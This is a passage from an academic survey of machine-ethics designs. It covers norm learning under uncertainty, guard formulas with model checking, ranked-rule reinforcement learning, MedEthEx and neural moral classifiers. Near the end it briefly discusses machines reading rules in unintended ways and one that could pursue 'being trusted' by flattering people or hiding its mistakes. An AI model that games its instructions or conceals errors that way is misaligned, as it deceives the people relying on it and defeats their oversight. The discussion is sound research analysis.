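|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
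| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Using computers in the boardroom | no data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |

Agent 1's intervals all contain the true share, and it correctly keeps [0, 1] where it has no data. Agent 2's intervals for the first three rows are narrower, and none contains the true share. It concludes that talking in the library is probably fine, because people in the boardroom talk. Sarathy and colleagues predicted the narrowing, since Agent 2 counts the threshold observations twice. They present the outcome as a strength of the model, which reproduces how two learners with different senses can come to believe different things. For anyone who wants to use the robot, though, the outcome is a warning, because more evidence narrows the interval even when it comes from the wrong context. Agent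 2 would also be less inclined than Agent 1 to ask for help, since its narrower intervals make it look better informed.

### What people tell a learner

A robot can weigh people's statements by how much it trusts them. Dempster-Shafer theory is well suited to this because it can represent a statement that rules out one possibility without choosing among the rest. Suppose whispering at the checkout desk is either required, forbidden or optional. A librarian says, "You don't have to whisper here." This rules out "required", so the robot can put a mass of 0.8 on "optional or forbidden" and leave 0.2 uncommitted in case the librarian is mistaken. Then an irritable reader says, "Whisper!" The robot trusts this less, so it puts 0.4 on "required" and leaves 0.6 uncommitted.

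The classic way to merge two such statements, Dempster's rule of combination, multiplies the masses and keeps whatever the two have in common:

- "optional or forbidden": 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- "required": 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08
- uncommitted: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
- contradiction, where both speakers are taken to be right: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32

The rule discards the contradiction and divides the remaining values by their sum, 0.68. The result is about 0.71 for "optional or forbidden", 0.12 for "required" and 0.18 uncommitted, so the interval for "whispering is required" is [0.12, 0.29].

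Unlike the running average, this rule gives the same result in either order, but a robot that processed the librarian's remark twice would grow more certain for no good reason. If it gave one speaker a mass of 1, no number of people disagreeing could change its belief, so a designer should leave some mass uncommitted. The rule also takes the 0.8 and 0.4 as given. No combination rule determines how far to trust a speaker, which is the problem Briggs's gullible robots failed to solve.

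### Inferring norms from behaviour

Much of the evidence a robot could learn norms from is behaviour, which is harder to interpret than speech. To illustrate how people learn norms, Sarathy and colleagues imagine a newcomer who sees somebody eating in a library armchair, near a sign that forbids food. Their data format treats seeing someone do something as a "yes" to whether it is allowed, but the eater may know the rule and be breaking it out of hunger. To tell a permitted act from a violation, the learner needs some account of why people act as they do.

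*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) represents an uncertain norm with a small Bayesian network. The network has nodes for whether the norm exists, what each person wants, and what each person does. Each link gives the probability of an action or a desire given its causes. Everyone in the place shares the norm, but each person has their own desires, so a learner can combine evidence about the norm from several people.

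In an example with invented numbers, a traveller in a foreign cafeteria thinks there is a 50% chance that diners are expected to return their trays. If the norm exists, 90% of diners return them, and if not, 30% do.

1. Someone returns a tray. The probability of the norm rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.
2. Someone else leaves a tray on the table. The probability falls to 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.175) = 0.30.
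3. A third person scolds the second. If the norm exists, this happens 30% of the time after a violation, and otherwise 2% of the time. The probability rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.014) = 0.87.

A traveller who sees one diner return a tray and another get scolded for leaving theirs is more certain that trays should be returned than if they had seen only the first diner. A learner that only counted what people did would have evenly split evidence, with one tray returned and one left.

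Tan and Ong tested whether people reason like this by showing 200 Americans two illustrated stories, one about returning a tray and one about littering. Some participants supplied the probabilities that went into the model, such as how likely someone who wants to litter is to do it if there is a norm against it. Others saw what the characters did and judged how likely it was that the norm existed. In both stories, people's confidence in the norm fell after a violation and rose again when an onlooker objected, as the model predicts.

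It is less clear which version of the model fits best. Tan and Ong compared one in which norms affect action both directly and by changing what people want, one in which norms and desires are independent causes, and one in which norms work only through desires. For littering, the first version fitted best, correlating with people's judgments at 0.93, against 0.89 and 0.83 for the others. For trays, it came last, at 0.94 against 0.97 and 0.98, and a model without norms also reached 0.94. Such high correlations are easy to get from a small number of averaged judgments, so the direction in which people changed their minds is better evidence than the fit.

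A Bayesian can avoid the defect that the traveller's 0.87 seems to share with the designer's 0.5 by keeping a probability for each possible share of the community that endorses the norm, rather than a single number. Before any answers, all shares from 0 to 100% might be equally likely. After 300 answers, 150 of them yes, nearly all the probability lies between 44% and 56%. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but the spread is much narrower after the answers. With Dempster-Shafer theory, the learner also need not say in advance how likely each share is, which is useful when there is no basis for doing so. Philosophers also disagree about which formalism is better in principle. Smith (2022) argues that belief functions, the mathematical objects of Dempster-Shafer theory, are more faithful to the idea that belief should respect the evidence than a rival formalism that uses imprecise probabilities.

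### A learner among apple thieves

Tan later took the idea from picture stories to a simulated society in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024). Agents in this society gather apples, which grow more slowly when the river is polluted, and some orchards belong to particular agents. A newcomer watches three experienced agents who follow five norms. One norm requires an agent in the role of cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted.

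The newcomer has a list of 68 possible norms, each written as an explicit rule, and stores the probability that the other agents are following each one. When an agent acts, the newcomer calculates how likely that action would be for someone who wants apples and obeys a given norm. If an agent walks around a full apple tree in somebody else's orchard, a property norm explains this much better than selfishness does.

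The newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, where earlier methods that learn habits by trial and error had needed millions. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. For example, it accepted a rule that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. Nobody ever broke this imaginary rule, because the cleaner kept the river from getting that dirty. The newcomer also accepted several overlapping versions of one rule with different thresholds, because the program updates each candidate separately and so cannot account for one already explaining the evidence for another.

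The newcomer also made the opposite mistake of missing a real norm. The farmer had a duty to pay the cleaner in apples, but this meant running after the cleaner, and the farmer often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer's confidence in that duty was only 0.4. It mistook a norm that was hard to keep for one that did not exist. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that many human obligations are hard to fulfil but still apply. For a moral machine, missing such duties matters more than learning surplus rules, since the duties people most often fail to meet may be among the important ones.

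In another experiment, three newcomers with no experienced agents to copy tried out tentative norms, watched each other, and converged on a shared set. Many of these norms served no purpose. The agents had a built-in motive to obey whatever they believed the norms to be, so a rule could survive just because everyone expected it.

### Exact answers at speed

Exact inference in Bayesian networks is intractable in general, as Stenseke stressed. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, address this by restricting the representation to a kind of circuit that gives the probability of every combination of yes-or-no facts about a situation, the decision and the outcome. A program can learn the circuit from data, and a person can add logical constraints, such as that a patient cannot both have surgery and not have it. Computing the probability of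 one fact given others then takes time proportional to the size of the circuit.

Hammond and Belle also compute blame, as Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner define it. The blame for an action is the extra chance of the bad outcome compared with an alternative, reduced if the alternative would have been costly. Suppose a robot leaves a spill on the floor, which gives a 0.3 chance that somebody slips, and fetching a mop would have cut that to 0.1. If fetching the mop had a cost of 0.25, on a scale where a cost of 1 would remove all blame, the blame is (0.3 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.15.

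The speed guarantee does not extend to calculating blame, which Hammond and Belle show still takes time that grows exponentially with the number of facts. The constraints reduce the work by removing impossible situations from the sum. In one of their models, 180 situations remained out of 2^23, or more than eight million. The reduction may not be as large in an open-ended setting such as a hospital ward, where far fewer situations are impossible.

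Hammond and Belle tested the system on three data sets. It recovered the strategy used to generate artificial records of lung cancer treatment. In a small survey about runaway trolleys, the model's most probable decision matched the majority's choice in all 30 scenarios, though the model had learned from that same survey. The results were worse on the third data set, which came from a team-management game that more than 1,000 people had played. The system learns how much people value an outcome by assuming that they choose a course of action in proportion to how good they expect it to be. But there was no obvious link between how often players used a strategy and how happy they were with the result, and the learned values nearly copied how often each outcome had occurred. Hammond and Belle attribute this to the game and keep the assumption, which they find highly plausible. The assumption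 would be risky for learning morality, because people often do what they think is wrong, and the system would infer, for example, that commuters who leave litter on a train value litter.

### When one number stands for two things

Treating how often something happens as a measure of how much it matters confuses frequency with importance. A similar confusion can arise between how likely a norm is to hold and how strongly people demand that others follow it. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (Upreti, Ciupa and Belle, 2025) proposes a knowledge store that has this second confusion. The store lists the relevant features of a situation ("circumstantial dicta") and the moral objectives ("ethical prescripts"). It holds the probability of each feature and, for each feature, the probability of giving priority to each objective. A table then combines objectives and features, and each entry is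 a weight multiplied by that second probability. Upreti and colleagues list five properties they want such a system to have, for example that small changes in context should cause only small changes in priorities. They sketch how one might prove these properties, but they have not built or tested a system.

The proposal requires the probabilities of the objectives to add up to 1 for each feature. A robot that is certain a patient's question calls for both honesty and kindness can therefore give each 0.5. A robot that knows only one of the two applies, but has no idea which, would store the same numbers. But the first robot should look for an answer that is both honest and kind, while the second should find out which is wanted.

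Multiplying a norm's weight by its probability loses further information. Suppose a hospital robot has seen one nurse turn back at a door with a red sign. It thinks there is a 0.1 chance that nobody may enter, and gives that norm a weight of 100 because breaking it would be very serious. It is certain that it should not block the corridor, and gives that norm a weight of 10. Both products are 10, so they don't show which norm the robot is unsure about.

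| Norm | Chance it holds | Cost of breaking it | Product | If a nurse confirms the norm | If a nurse denies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not enter behind the red sign | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Do not block the corridor | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | (no need to ask) |

If the robot had to break one of these norms immediately, treating them as equal would be reasonable, since the product is the expected loss. But if it stores only the product, which is ten for both norms, it cannot determine that asking the nearest nurse would be very useful in one case and useless in the other, or what to change when the nurse replies.

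Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents store a probability for each norm and, separately, a cost for breaking it. In the general theory, the agent subtracts the expected cost from its reward. The simulations simplified this: the newcomer obeyed a norm only if its probability passed a cut-off, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan counted a norm as acquired at 0.95. A robot with such a cut-off would walk past the red sign. Wen and colleagues also apply a cut-off, to the centre of the interval, and the number of norms they accept drops from 115 at a cut-off of 0.5 to 6 at 0.81. That does little harm with requests for noodles. For moral norms, the cut-off would have to be lower for worse violations, which a designer can arrange only if the store records how bad each violation is.

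The intervals that Sarathy and colleagues assign to norms don't represent how serious a violation is. "Must not yell" in the library gets [0.9, 1] because nearly everyone agrees with it, and "must not stab anyone" would get the same. A robot that used the interval as a weight in its planning would treat a shout and a stabbing as equally grave, and would rate shouting as worse with each additional witness against it. The interval also doesn't determine which norm takes priority when two conflict, so a designer has to store priorities or have the machine learn them.

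The share of people who endorse a norm is a third, separate quantity. After many answers, the interval closes in on that share. If 126 of 300 people think one may talk in the library, the interval ends up near [0.42, 0.42]. But on the view of Malle and colleagues that a norm typically needs a majority behind it, the chance that talking is permitted is well under 1%, not 42%, because 42% support among 300 people makes it very unlikely that a majority of the whole group agrees.

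Averages of norm strength mislead in the same way. If two of the four nurses think the robot must tell the patient her results and the other two think it must not, the average on Malle and colleagues' scale of demand is 0.5, which means "permitted". The robot would then treat telling her as optional, which none of the nurses believes.

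## Symbolic designs that make rules depend on context

The designer of a symbolic system can write down when each rule applies and which rule gives way in a conflict, so the system does not have to average the nurses' answers. Designers have done this by putting a condition in front of each context-specific rule, ranking the rules, and having a program infer a principle from cases that experts have already settled.

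### Guard formulas

Most explicit ethical agents work from something like a table of values or a list of prohibitions. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, call this the ethical encoding and ask how it should change with the situation. They attach each change to a guard formula, a logical statement such as "it is night", and the program makes the change whenever the guard is true.

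Their simplest example is a program that saves energy in a home. Every ten minutes it looks for lights that are on, adds up the value of switching them off, and switches them off if the total is above zero. Having the lights off is always worth 1, because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 by day and in the evening but 0 at night, when people are asleep.

| Time | Would switching off make it hard to see? | Calculation | Result |
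|---|---|---|---|
| Day | No | 1 | Switch off |
| Evening | Yes | 1 − 10 = −9 | Leave on |
| Night | Yes | 1 + 0 = 1 | Switch off |

The program applies the same values in the day and in the evening. It treats the two differently only because it includes the fact that lamps make no difference in daylight. This is demand (c), the need for non-moral knowledge. The night guard instead changes how much visibility matters. It is too crude, because it would turn off the lamp of somebody reading in bed. In a fuller version, Dennis and colleagues use the guard "it is night and people are awake", under which visibility matters again.

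The full program, JUNO, repeats a cycle. It collects facts from its surroundings, draws simple inferences, resets its values to a default set, and applies the change attached to every guard that is now true. The reset removes values from contexts that no longer apply. JUNO then passes the result to HERA, an existing ethical reasoner, which determines which actions are permissible. JUNO carries out one of them.

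HERA can apply different ethical theories, and the same guards work with each. Dennis and colleagues tested JUNO on a house that can turn on the lights, switch on a games console (which keeps the children quiet) or evacuate everyone. With a utilitarian reasoner, the house switches on the console whenever the children are noisy and a parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. With a reasoner that follows Kant's principle against using people merely as means, it switches on the console only when the parent wants to wrap presents, because the children benefit from the presents but not from the parent's television. The Kantian reasoner can only rule actions out. On an evening when the children are quiet, it doesn't rank turning on the lights above evacuating the house, so a utilitarian calculation has to choose among the actions it allows.

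JUNO does not allow two guards to give different values to the same thing if both guards could ever be true at once. Suppose a designer enters "in a library, loudness is worth −5" and "if there is smoke, loudness is worth +5". A library can fill with smoke, so JUNO does not allow this pair. The designer has to change the first guard to "in a library without smoke", and change it again for each exception that turns up later. A guard can therefore meet demand (b), that the weight of one feature depends on the others present, but only for combinations that somebody has thought of. Dennis and colleagues leave the handling of conflicting contexts to future work.

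### Checking every listed context

Because the guards are explicit and finite in number, a second program can examine all of them. Model checking means building a formal model of a system and testing whether a stated property holds on every possible run. If the property fails, the checker returns the run in which it failed. For JUNO, the runs differ in which guards are true and in the order in which they change. Five independent conditions give 32 combinations, and the checker also follows the possible sequences of combinations.

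Dennis and colleagues used the checker to prove that both the utilitarian and the Kantian versions of the agent eventually try to evacuate the house whenever they believe there is a fire. Such a proof is useful when users edit the values themselves, as parents might when they change their minds about screen time. If a parent valued quiet so highly that the agent would choose the console over evacuation, the checker could find the dangerous combination of noisy children, television and fire before the new values were used. Checking also lets the law or the wider community require properties that no user's edits may remove.

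The guarantee depends on how the property is worded. "Believes" means that the statement is in the program's store of facts, and JUNO treats any guard condition missing from that store as false. If the smoke detector is broken, the house could burn down without violating the property. "Eventually" sets no deadline. The checker tests only the properties people specify, so it does not protect stakeholders whom nobody consulted. Dennis and colleagues raise this problem in their ethics statement, where they also acknowledge that the same machinery could encode unethical behaviour just as well.

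### Rules ranked by priority

If the rules are ranked, the designer doesn't have to write every exception into a guard. "If there is smoke, shout" can outrank "in a library, be quiet" without any change to the library rule. The philosopher John Horty developed a theory of reasons along these lines, in which a reason is a default rule that leads from a fact to something the fact counts in favour of.

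Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, propose to build Horty's theory into an agent that learns by reinforcement, that is, by trial and error with rewards. Their example is a simulated robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge as fast as it can. People wander about, and some fall into the water and drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot steps onto a part of the bridge where somebody is standing, it pushes that person in. It has two rules:

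- If someone is on the bridge, wait.
- If someone is drowning, rescue them.

The rescue rule has the higher priority. In the hard case, one person is drowning while another blocks the way on the bridge. The robot's starting facts are that someone is on the bridge, someone is drowning, and it cannot both wait and rescue.

Horty's method looks for a set of rules that an ideal reasoner could accept. It takes each candidate set in turn and asks which rules are binding for someone who has adopted that set. A rule is binding if it passes three tests:

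1. Its premise is true.
2. Its conclusion does not contradict the facts combined with what the candidate set recommends.
3. No rule of higher priority whose premise is also true contradicts it.

A candidate set is acceptable if the rules that turn out to be binding are exactly the rules in the set. Two rules make four candidate sets:

| Candidate set | Binding rules if rescue ranks higher | Binding rules with no ranking |
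|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | Rescue | Wait, rescue |
| Wait | None | Wait (acceptable) |
| Rescue | Rescue (acceptable) | Rescue (acceptable) |
| Both rules | None | None |

In the second row, the rescue rule fails the second test for a robot that has adopted "wait", because waiting makes the rescue impossible. The waiting rule fails the third test, because the rescue rule outranks it. No rule is binding, so this set is not acceptable, which leaves only the set containing the rescue rule. Without the ranking, both sets are acceptable, and the robot picks one at random.

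The robot also has to work out whether it can do both, which depends on where everyone is. Baum and colleagues identify each obligation with the next steps that would begin to fulfil it. In the hard case, rescuing starts with a step down onto the bridge, and waiting allows any step except that one. No step appears on both lists, so the robot records a conflict. If the drowning person were within arm's reach, pulling them out would be on both lists and both rules would be binding. Once the robot has an acceptable set of rules, it removes every step that breaks one of them and chooses the remaining step that best serves the delivery.

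One weakness of priorities, compared with penalties, is that small violations cannot add up to a large one. They can in the algorithm from Malle and colleagues that weighs the strength of a norm against the length of its violation. Under a priority order, one drowning person takes precedence over any number of people on the bridge, however slight the danger of drowning and however certain the collision. The order is also fixed. If waiting ought to come first when the person in the water has a lifebelt, somebody has to add another rule for that combination. Holists about reasons expect such exceptions everywhere.

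### Learning from a moral judge

The robot starts with no rules and learns them from what Baum and colleagues call a moral judge, a person or a program that responds when the robot has done wrong. The judge supplies what the robot should have done and the reason for it. A course of instruction could run as follows:

1. The robot walks past a drowning person. The judge tells it that it should have rescued them, because they were drowning. The robot adds the rescue rule.
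2. It learns the waiting rule in the same way.
3. In the hard case it has no ranking yet, picks the waiting rule at random, and lets the person drown. The judge repeats the first remark. Since the robot already has that rule, it now ranks it above the rule it acted on.

People often correct one another in this way, and a judge never has to say how many points a life is worth. But one remark about one case determines which of the two rules wins whenever they conflict later.

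Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research. Suppose a second judge tells the robot that it should have waited, so that each rule now outranks the other. Horty's theory excludes circular rankings, but the published learning procedure does not check for them. Under the three tests, each rule defeats the other, so the only acceptable set is the empty one. The robot then has no obligation and is free to carry its package straight through the person on the bridge, which neither judge wanted.

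Baum and colleagues distinguish between an action justified by the reasons the agent has and one justified by all the reasons there are. The design guarantees only the first kind of justification. For example, a robot that has not yet learned about drowning would be justified in this sense if it walked past a drowning person.

### What the follow-up built and measured

In the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built and tested the robot. Explicit rules determine what it ought to do, and neural networks control how it does it. One network learned to deliver packages, another to rescue people quickly, and a third to recognise steps that would push somebody into the water. Dargasz changed the waiting rule to "do not push anyone off the bridge". After the networks had trained for thousands of practice runs,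 a judge program with hand-written rules gave the robot feedback for 100 more. By the end, the robot had learned both rules and ranked the rescue first.

Dargasz then ran it 1,000 times. For comparison, she trained a second robot without any rules, on a single reward that combined delivering, rescuing and not pushing. She used an existing method to calculate how much weight the moral part of the reward needed for the behaviour with the highest reward to also be ethical.

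| Over 1,000 runs | Robot with ranked rules | Robot trained on rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The robot with rules detected a conflict between its obligations in 44 runs and pushed people 44 times. So it pushed people only where its ranking required it to, as anyone could have predicted by reading the ranking.

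The reward-trained robot rescued people just as reliably and pushed nobody. The two robots faced different random events, so their runs can't be compared case by case, but the result suggests that many of the 44 conflicts were avoidable. A robot could have waited for the person on the bridge to move on and still reached the swimmer in time. The program could not take this option into account because it counts only one next step as fulfilling the duty to rescue, the one its rescue network rates highest. Anybody standing on the fastest route therefore creates a conflict, even if a short delay would do no harm. Dargasz defends the ranking for a judge who cannot tell how long the swimmer will stay afloat or whether a collision would knock the other person in. The reward-trained robot, however, had learned the effect of a delay from experience.

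Although the robot succeeds, it cannot give reasons for its actions, and the method for setting its reward works only when each action has one possible result.

Another experiment shows that adding a rule to a machine after training can stop it from doing its job. Dargasz gave the simulated world two bridges and placed a person who never moved on the shorter route. The robot's delivery network, trained without the rule against pushing, learned to walk straight through that person. With the rule switched on after this training, the robot kept trying the blocked bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 runs. When Dargasz trained the network with the rule already in force, the robot took the other bridge, delivered all 1,000 packages and pushed nobody.

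### A principle learned from medical cases

A plain ranking of duties ignores how strongly each duty applies in a given case. A doctor's duty to prevent harm might outweigh a patient's wish to be left alone when the harm is grave and the wish confused, but not when the harm is trivial. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that learns such trade-offs from examples.

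Anderson and colleagues' first program, JEREMY, applied utilitarianism. It multiplied each person's pleasure, from −2 to 2, by its likelihood (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2) and recommended the action with the highest sum. They gave up the theory because it would allow killing one person to save five. They turned instead to duties of the kind that W. D. Ross listed, any of which can give way to a stronger one. Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition, but Anderson and colleagues thought this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing, so they wanted a procedure for resolving the conflicts.

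MedEthEx deals only with whether a health worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a score from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (greatest satisfaction) for each of three duties: preventing harm, doing good, and respecting the patient's autonomy.

In one of the training cases, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would let him live a few more months in fairly little pain. He has convinced himself, despite clear evidence, that he no longer has cancer.

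| Duty | Try again | Accept | Try again minus accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Doing good | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Respecting autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |

Accepting the patient's refusal scores only +1 for autonomy because the refusal rests on a delusion; it would score +2 if the decision were fully autonomous. The ethicists' verdict is to try again.

The program received this case and three others. In one, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, on long-standing religious grounds. In another, a patient refuses a medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour that it is unsafe. The doctor should accept both refusals. In the last, a patient refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face because of what his doctor takes to be depression, and the doctor should try again to change his mind.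 Each case was also used with its preference reversed, as an example of a wrong preference.

MedEthEx then used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. It found that one action is better than another if the differences in their scores meet any of these conditions:

- autonomy at least 3
- harm at least −1, good at least −3 and autonomy at least −1
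- harm at least 1 and autonomy at least −2
- good at least 3 and autonomy at least −2

For the cancer patient, trying again has the differences +2, +2 and −2, which meet the third condition. Accepting the refusal has −2, −2 and +2, which meet none. Under this principle, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would lead to any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

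Fixed weights could not have produced these verdicts from these scores. Call the weights of harm, good and autonomy H, G and A. In the antibiotic case, accepting gains 3 points on autonomy and loses 4 on each of the others, so it wins only if 3A > 4H + 4G. In the cancer case, trying again wins only if 2H + 2G > 2A, or 4H + 4G > 4A. Both can be true only if 3A > 4A, which is impossible for a positive weight. Anderson and colleagues had chosen logical rules partly because they thought weights could not express how duties relate.

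The difficulty comes partly from the scoring scale, though. A fully autonomous refusal scores only one point more than a doubtful one. If the fully autonomous refusal scored 7 instead of 2, the weights H = 1.1, G = 0.6 and A = 1 would give the same answer as the learned principle in every case the program can represent. So whether duties seem to interact can depend on how they are scored.

There are only 18 such cases, and the four examples were enough to determine the answers to the other 14. This is a modest achievement because the correct answers came from the writings of two ethicists and from the project's own ethicist, and anyone could write out 18 answers by hand. The program adds a single sentence that a doctor can read and dispute.

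The conditions also cover comparisons that the examples don't support. The second one is true of an action that scores a point worse than its rival on all three duties, and even of an action compared with itself. The 18 cases include no such comparison, and Anderson and colleagues expect to tighten a condition when a counterexample appears. Still, the principle needs care when it is applied in a new setting, as it was in their later program EthEl, which reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm or lost benefit a missed dose could cause and how many hours that would take. The scores rise as time passes, until EthEl, following the principle, reminds the patient or, if the patient ignores the reminders, alerts someone.

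### Who supplies the facts

All of these programs receive their facts in a form that already contains much of the moral judgment. MedEthEx asks its user questions and turns the answers into scores. A refusal counts as fully autonomous only if the patient understands enough and is sufficiently free from outside pressure and from inner obstacles such as pain, irrational fear or the effects of medication. In the training cases, the religious patient's refusal counts as fully autonomous and the depressed patient's does not. Two doctors who accept the learned principle would still reach opposite answers if they disagreed about whether a particular patient's refusal was fully autonomous.

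The robot on the bridge needs a label indicating that someone is drowning. Baum and colleagues also assume that it has a list, for every possible position, of the steps that would begin each kind of action. The simulation can supply the label directly, but a machine beside a real river would have to tell a drowning person from a swimmer. It could fail at this even with perfect rules, just as Briggs's M1 failed among the soda cans.

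In return, when a symbolic machine goes wrong, its makers can find out where. If MedEthEx gives bad advice, someone can check the three scores and the four conditions to see whether the scoring or the principle is at fault. If the house fails to respond to a fire, the stored facts will show whether it registered the fire. A person who can see the scores can also object to them before anything goes wrong, as a patient might object to being scored as irrational.

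### One symbol, several readings

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, think that more careful listing will never be enough. They start from Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose pupil wrote 1004 after 1000, and argue roughly as follows:

1. No rule contains the criteria for its own application.
2. So any rule has indefinitely many readings, and some of them fit its words while offending against its purpose.
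3. A further rule to fix the right reading is open to the same trouble.
4. So a machine that is clever at finding means to its ends may always find a reading that its makers did not foresee and would not approve of.

Badea and Artus illustrate this with the "flying wedge" in American football, in which a whole team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged. The play broke no rule, and the rules didn't mention skill or flair, but the authorities banned it because it was dangerous and dull. Badea and Artus add that people sometimes discover what they value only when a new tactic threatens it, so nobody could have listed it earlier. They also think that the danger grows with a machine's power to affect the world. A poker program can interpret its rules in unintended ways without hurting anyone.

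Dargasz's robot shows the problem on a small scale. Her judge program interpreted "do not push anyone" as requiring the robot to stay off a bridge while somebody was on it. The robot's network had learned only to avoid collisions, because its reward penalised nothing else, so the robot walked onto the bridge and followed close behind people. The judge also required it to first rescue whoever had fallen in first, but the robot went to the nearest person, who might be someone it had just pushed in. The robot disregarded the judge's repeated objections because it already had the right rules in the right order, and the feedback could correct its reasons but not what it counted as a push.

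Even so, the argument proves less than it seems to. For a guard such as "it is night" in JUNO, the program only checks whether the statement is among its facts, so it has nothing to reinterpret. The designer may have defined night badly, but that mistake doesn't change as the program runs, and testing can uncover it. Surprising interpretations arise when part of the machine searches for ways to satisfy an instruction, as Dargasz's networks did. Badea and Artus themselves limit the problem to machines that can innovate. They also grant that all programming starts from symbols, and that some terms have clear definitions in a narrow domain, as "property" does in law.

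The existence of endless possible readings of a rule also doesn't mean that a machine will adopt a strange one. People follow rules successfully although the same readings are open to them, and testing a given machine can show whether its readings match theirs. In a world as small as Dargasz's, the two readings of "push" differ in a limited number of positions, and a designer can go through them and choose. Nobody can do that for a city, so the objection is strongest in open-ended settings, where listing the contexts is also hopeless.

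Badea and Artus propose to give machines explicit values that take precedence over their practical goals. They prefer values that depend on people's opinions, such as being trusted, to abstract ones such as honesty, because opinions can be measured. Seeamber and Badea (2023), in *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent*, describe values as a tether between what people mean and what the machine takes them to mean, and would have the machine call in human overseers when values conflict. But "being trusted" is also a symbol, and a machine could pursue it by flattering people or hiding its mistakes, which is the sort of reading the argument is about.

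They also propose giving a machine no more power to act than its reasoning can handle, which avoids this difficulty. JUNO's house can only control the lights and the games console and evacuate everyone. However oddly it came to interpret its instructions, the worst it could do is leave people in the dark, fail to get them out of a fire, or send them into the street for no reason.

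## Neural networks trained on moral cases

The designers of JUNO, MedEthEx and the robot on the bridge had to choose a form of rule for combining the features of a situation. The designer of a neural network instead supplies cases with verdicts, and training determines how the network combines the features.

### A feature that counts both ways

Suppose someone in a reading room has something to tell the people there. They may speak loudly or quietly, and there may or may not be smoke. A designer who uses fixed weights gives speaking a starting score b, adds f if the voice is loud and g if there is smoke, and counts speaking as acceptable if the total is above zero.

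| Voice | Smoke | Verdict | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | No | Acceptable | b > 0 |
| Loud | No | Wrong | b + f < 0 |
| Quiet | Yes | Wrong, since nobody hears the warning | b + g < 0 |
| Loud | Yes | Acceptable | b + f + g > 0 |

Loudness makes the act worse when there is no smoke and better when there is. Adding the first and last conditions gives 2b + f + g > 0, but adding the middle two gives 2b + f + g < 0, so no choice of weights fits all four rows.

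Adding a term that counts only when both features are present solves the problem. The score 1 − 2 × loud − 2 × smoke + 4 × (loud and smoke) gives 1, −1, −1 and 1 for the four rows. In a neural network, a hidden unit (one between the inputs and the output) can supply this term. It adds its two inputs, switches on only if the sum exceeds 1.5, which requires both features, and connects to the output with strength 4. Units in real networks usually switch on gradually, but they can do the same job. Many networks have no direct connections from input to output, so they need two hidden units for the four cases. One can respond to either feature and the other only to both, giving the score 1 − 2 × either + 2 × both.

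A designer could also write the extra term by hand, but with training, nobody has to suspect beforehand that smoke and loudness interact. The training program starts from random connection strengths, compares each output with the verdict, changes every strength slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. However, the examples have to include the combination. The simplest rule that fits the first three rows alone subtracts two points each for loudness and smoke, which would make a shouted fire warning the worst act of all, at −3.

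A trained network also has no rules to search through, so it avoids the problem that stopped Dennett's R2D1. Partly for this reason, the essay *Rules* draws on neural networks for another account of how people store moral knowledge.

### Jack, Jill and the violinist

The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained small neural networks to classify cases of killing and allowing to die. He explains in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) that he wants to understand how people reason about ethics, which is a separate aim from equipping robots to do so.

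Each case consists of an agent, an action and another person, followed by optional motives and consequences. The agents are Jack and Jill, the actions are killing and allowing to die, and there are six motives and eight consequences. Each phrase has its own pattern of numbers across eight input units. The network has 24 hidden units and one output, which should be 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. It receives a case one phrase at a time. After each phrase, 24 "context units" copy the hidden units' values and feed them back in with the next phrase, so the network processes "kills" together with the hidden values produced by "Jill".

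In the examples in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013), Jill may not kill Jack to make money, and Jack may not take revenge on Jill by letting her die. Jill may kill Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent when this saves many innocent lives.

Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing, and compared two ways of training the networks. In "straight" training the target was zero until the case was complete, while in "subcase" training the network had to classify the case as it came in. He found that subcase training was always faster and worked for some networks that could not learn the task with straight training.

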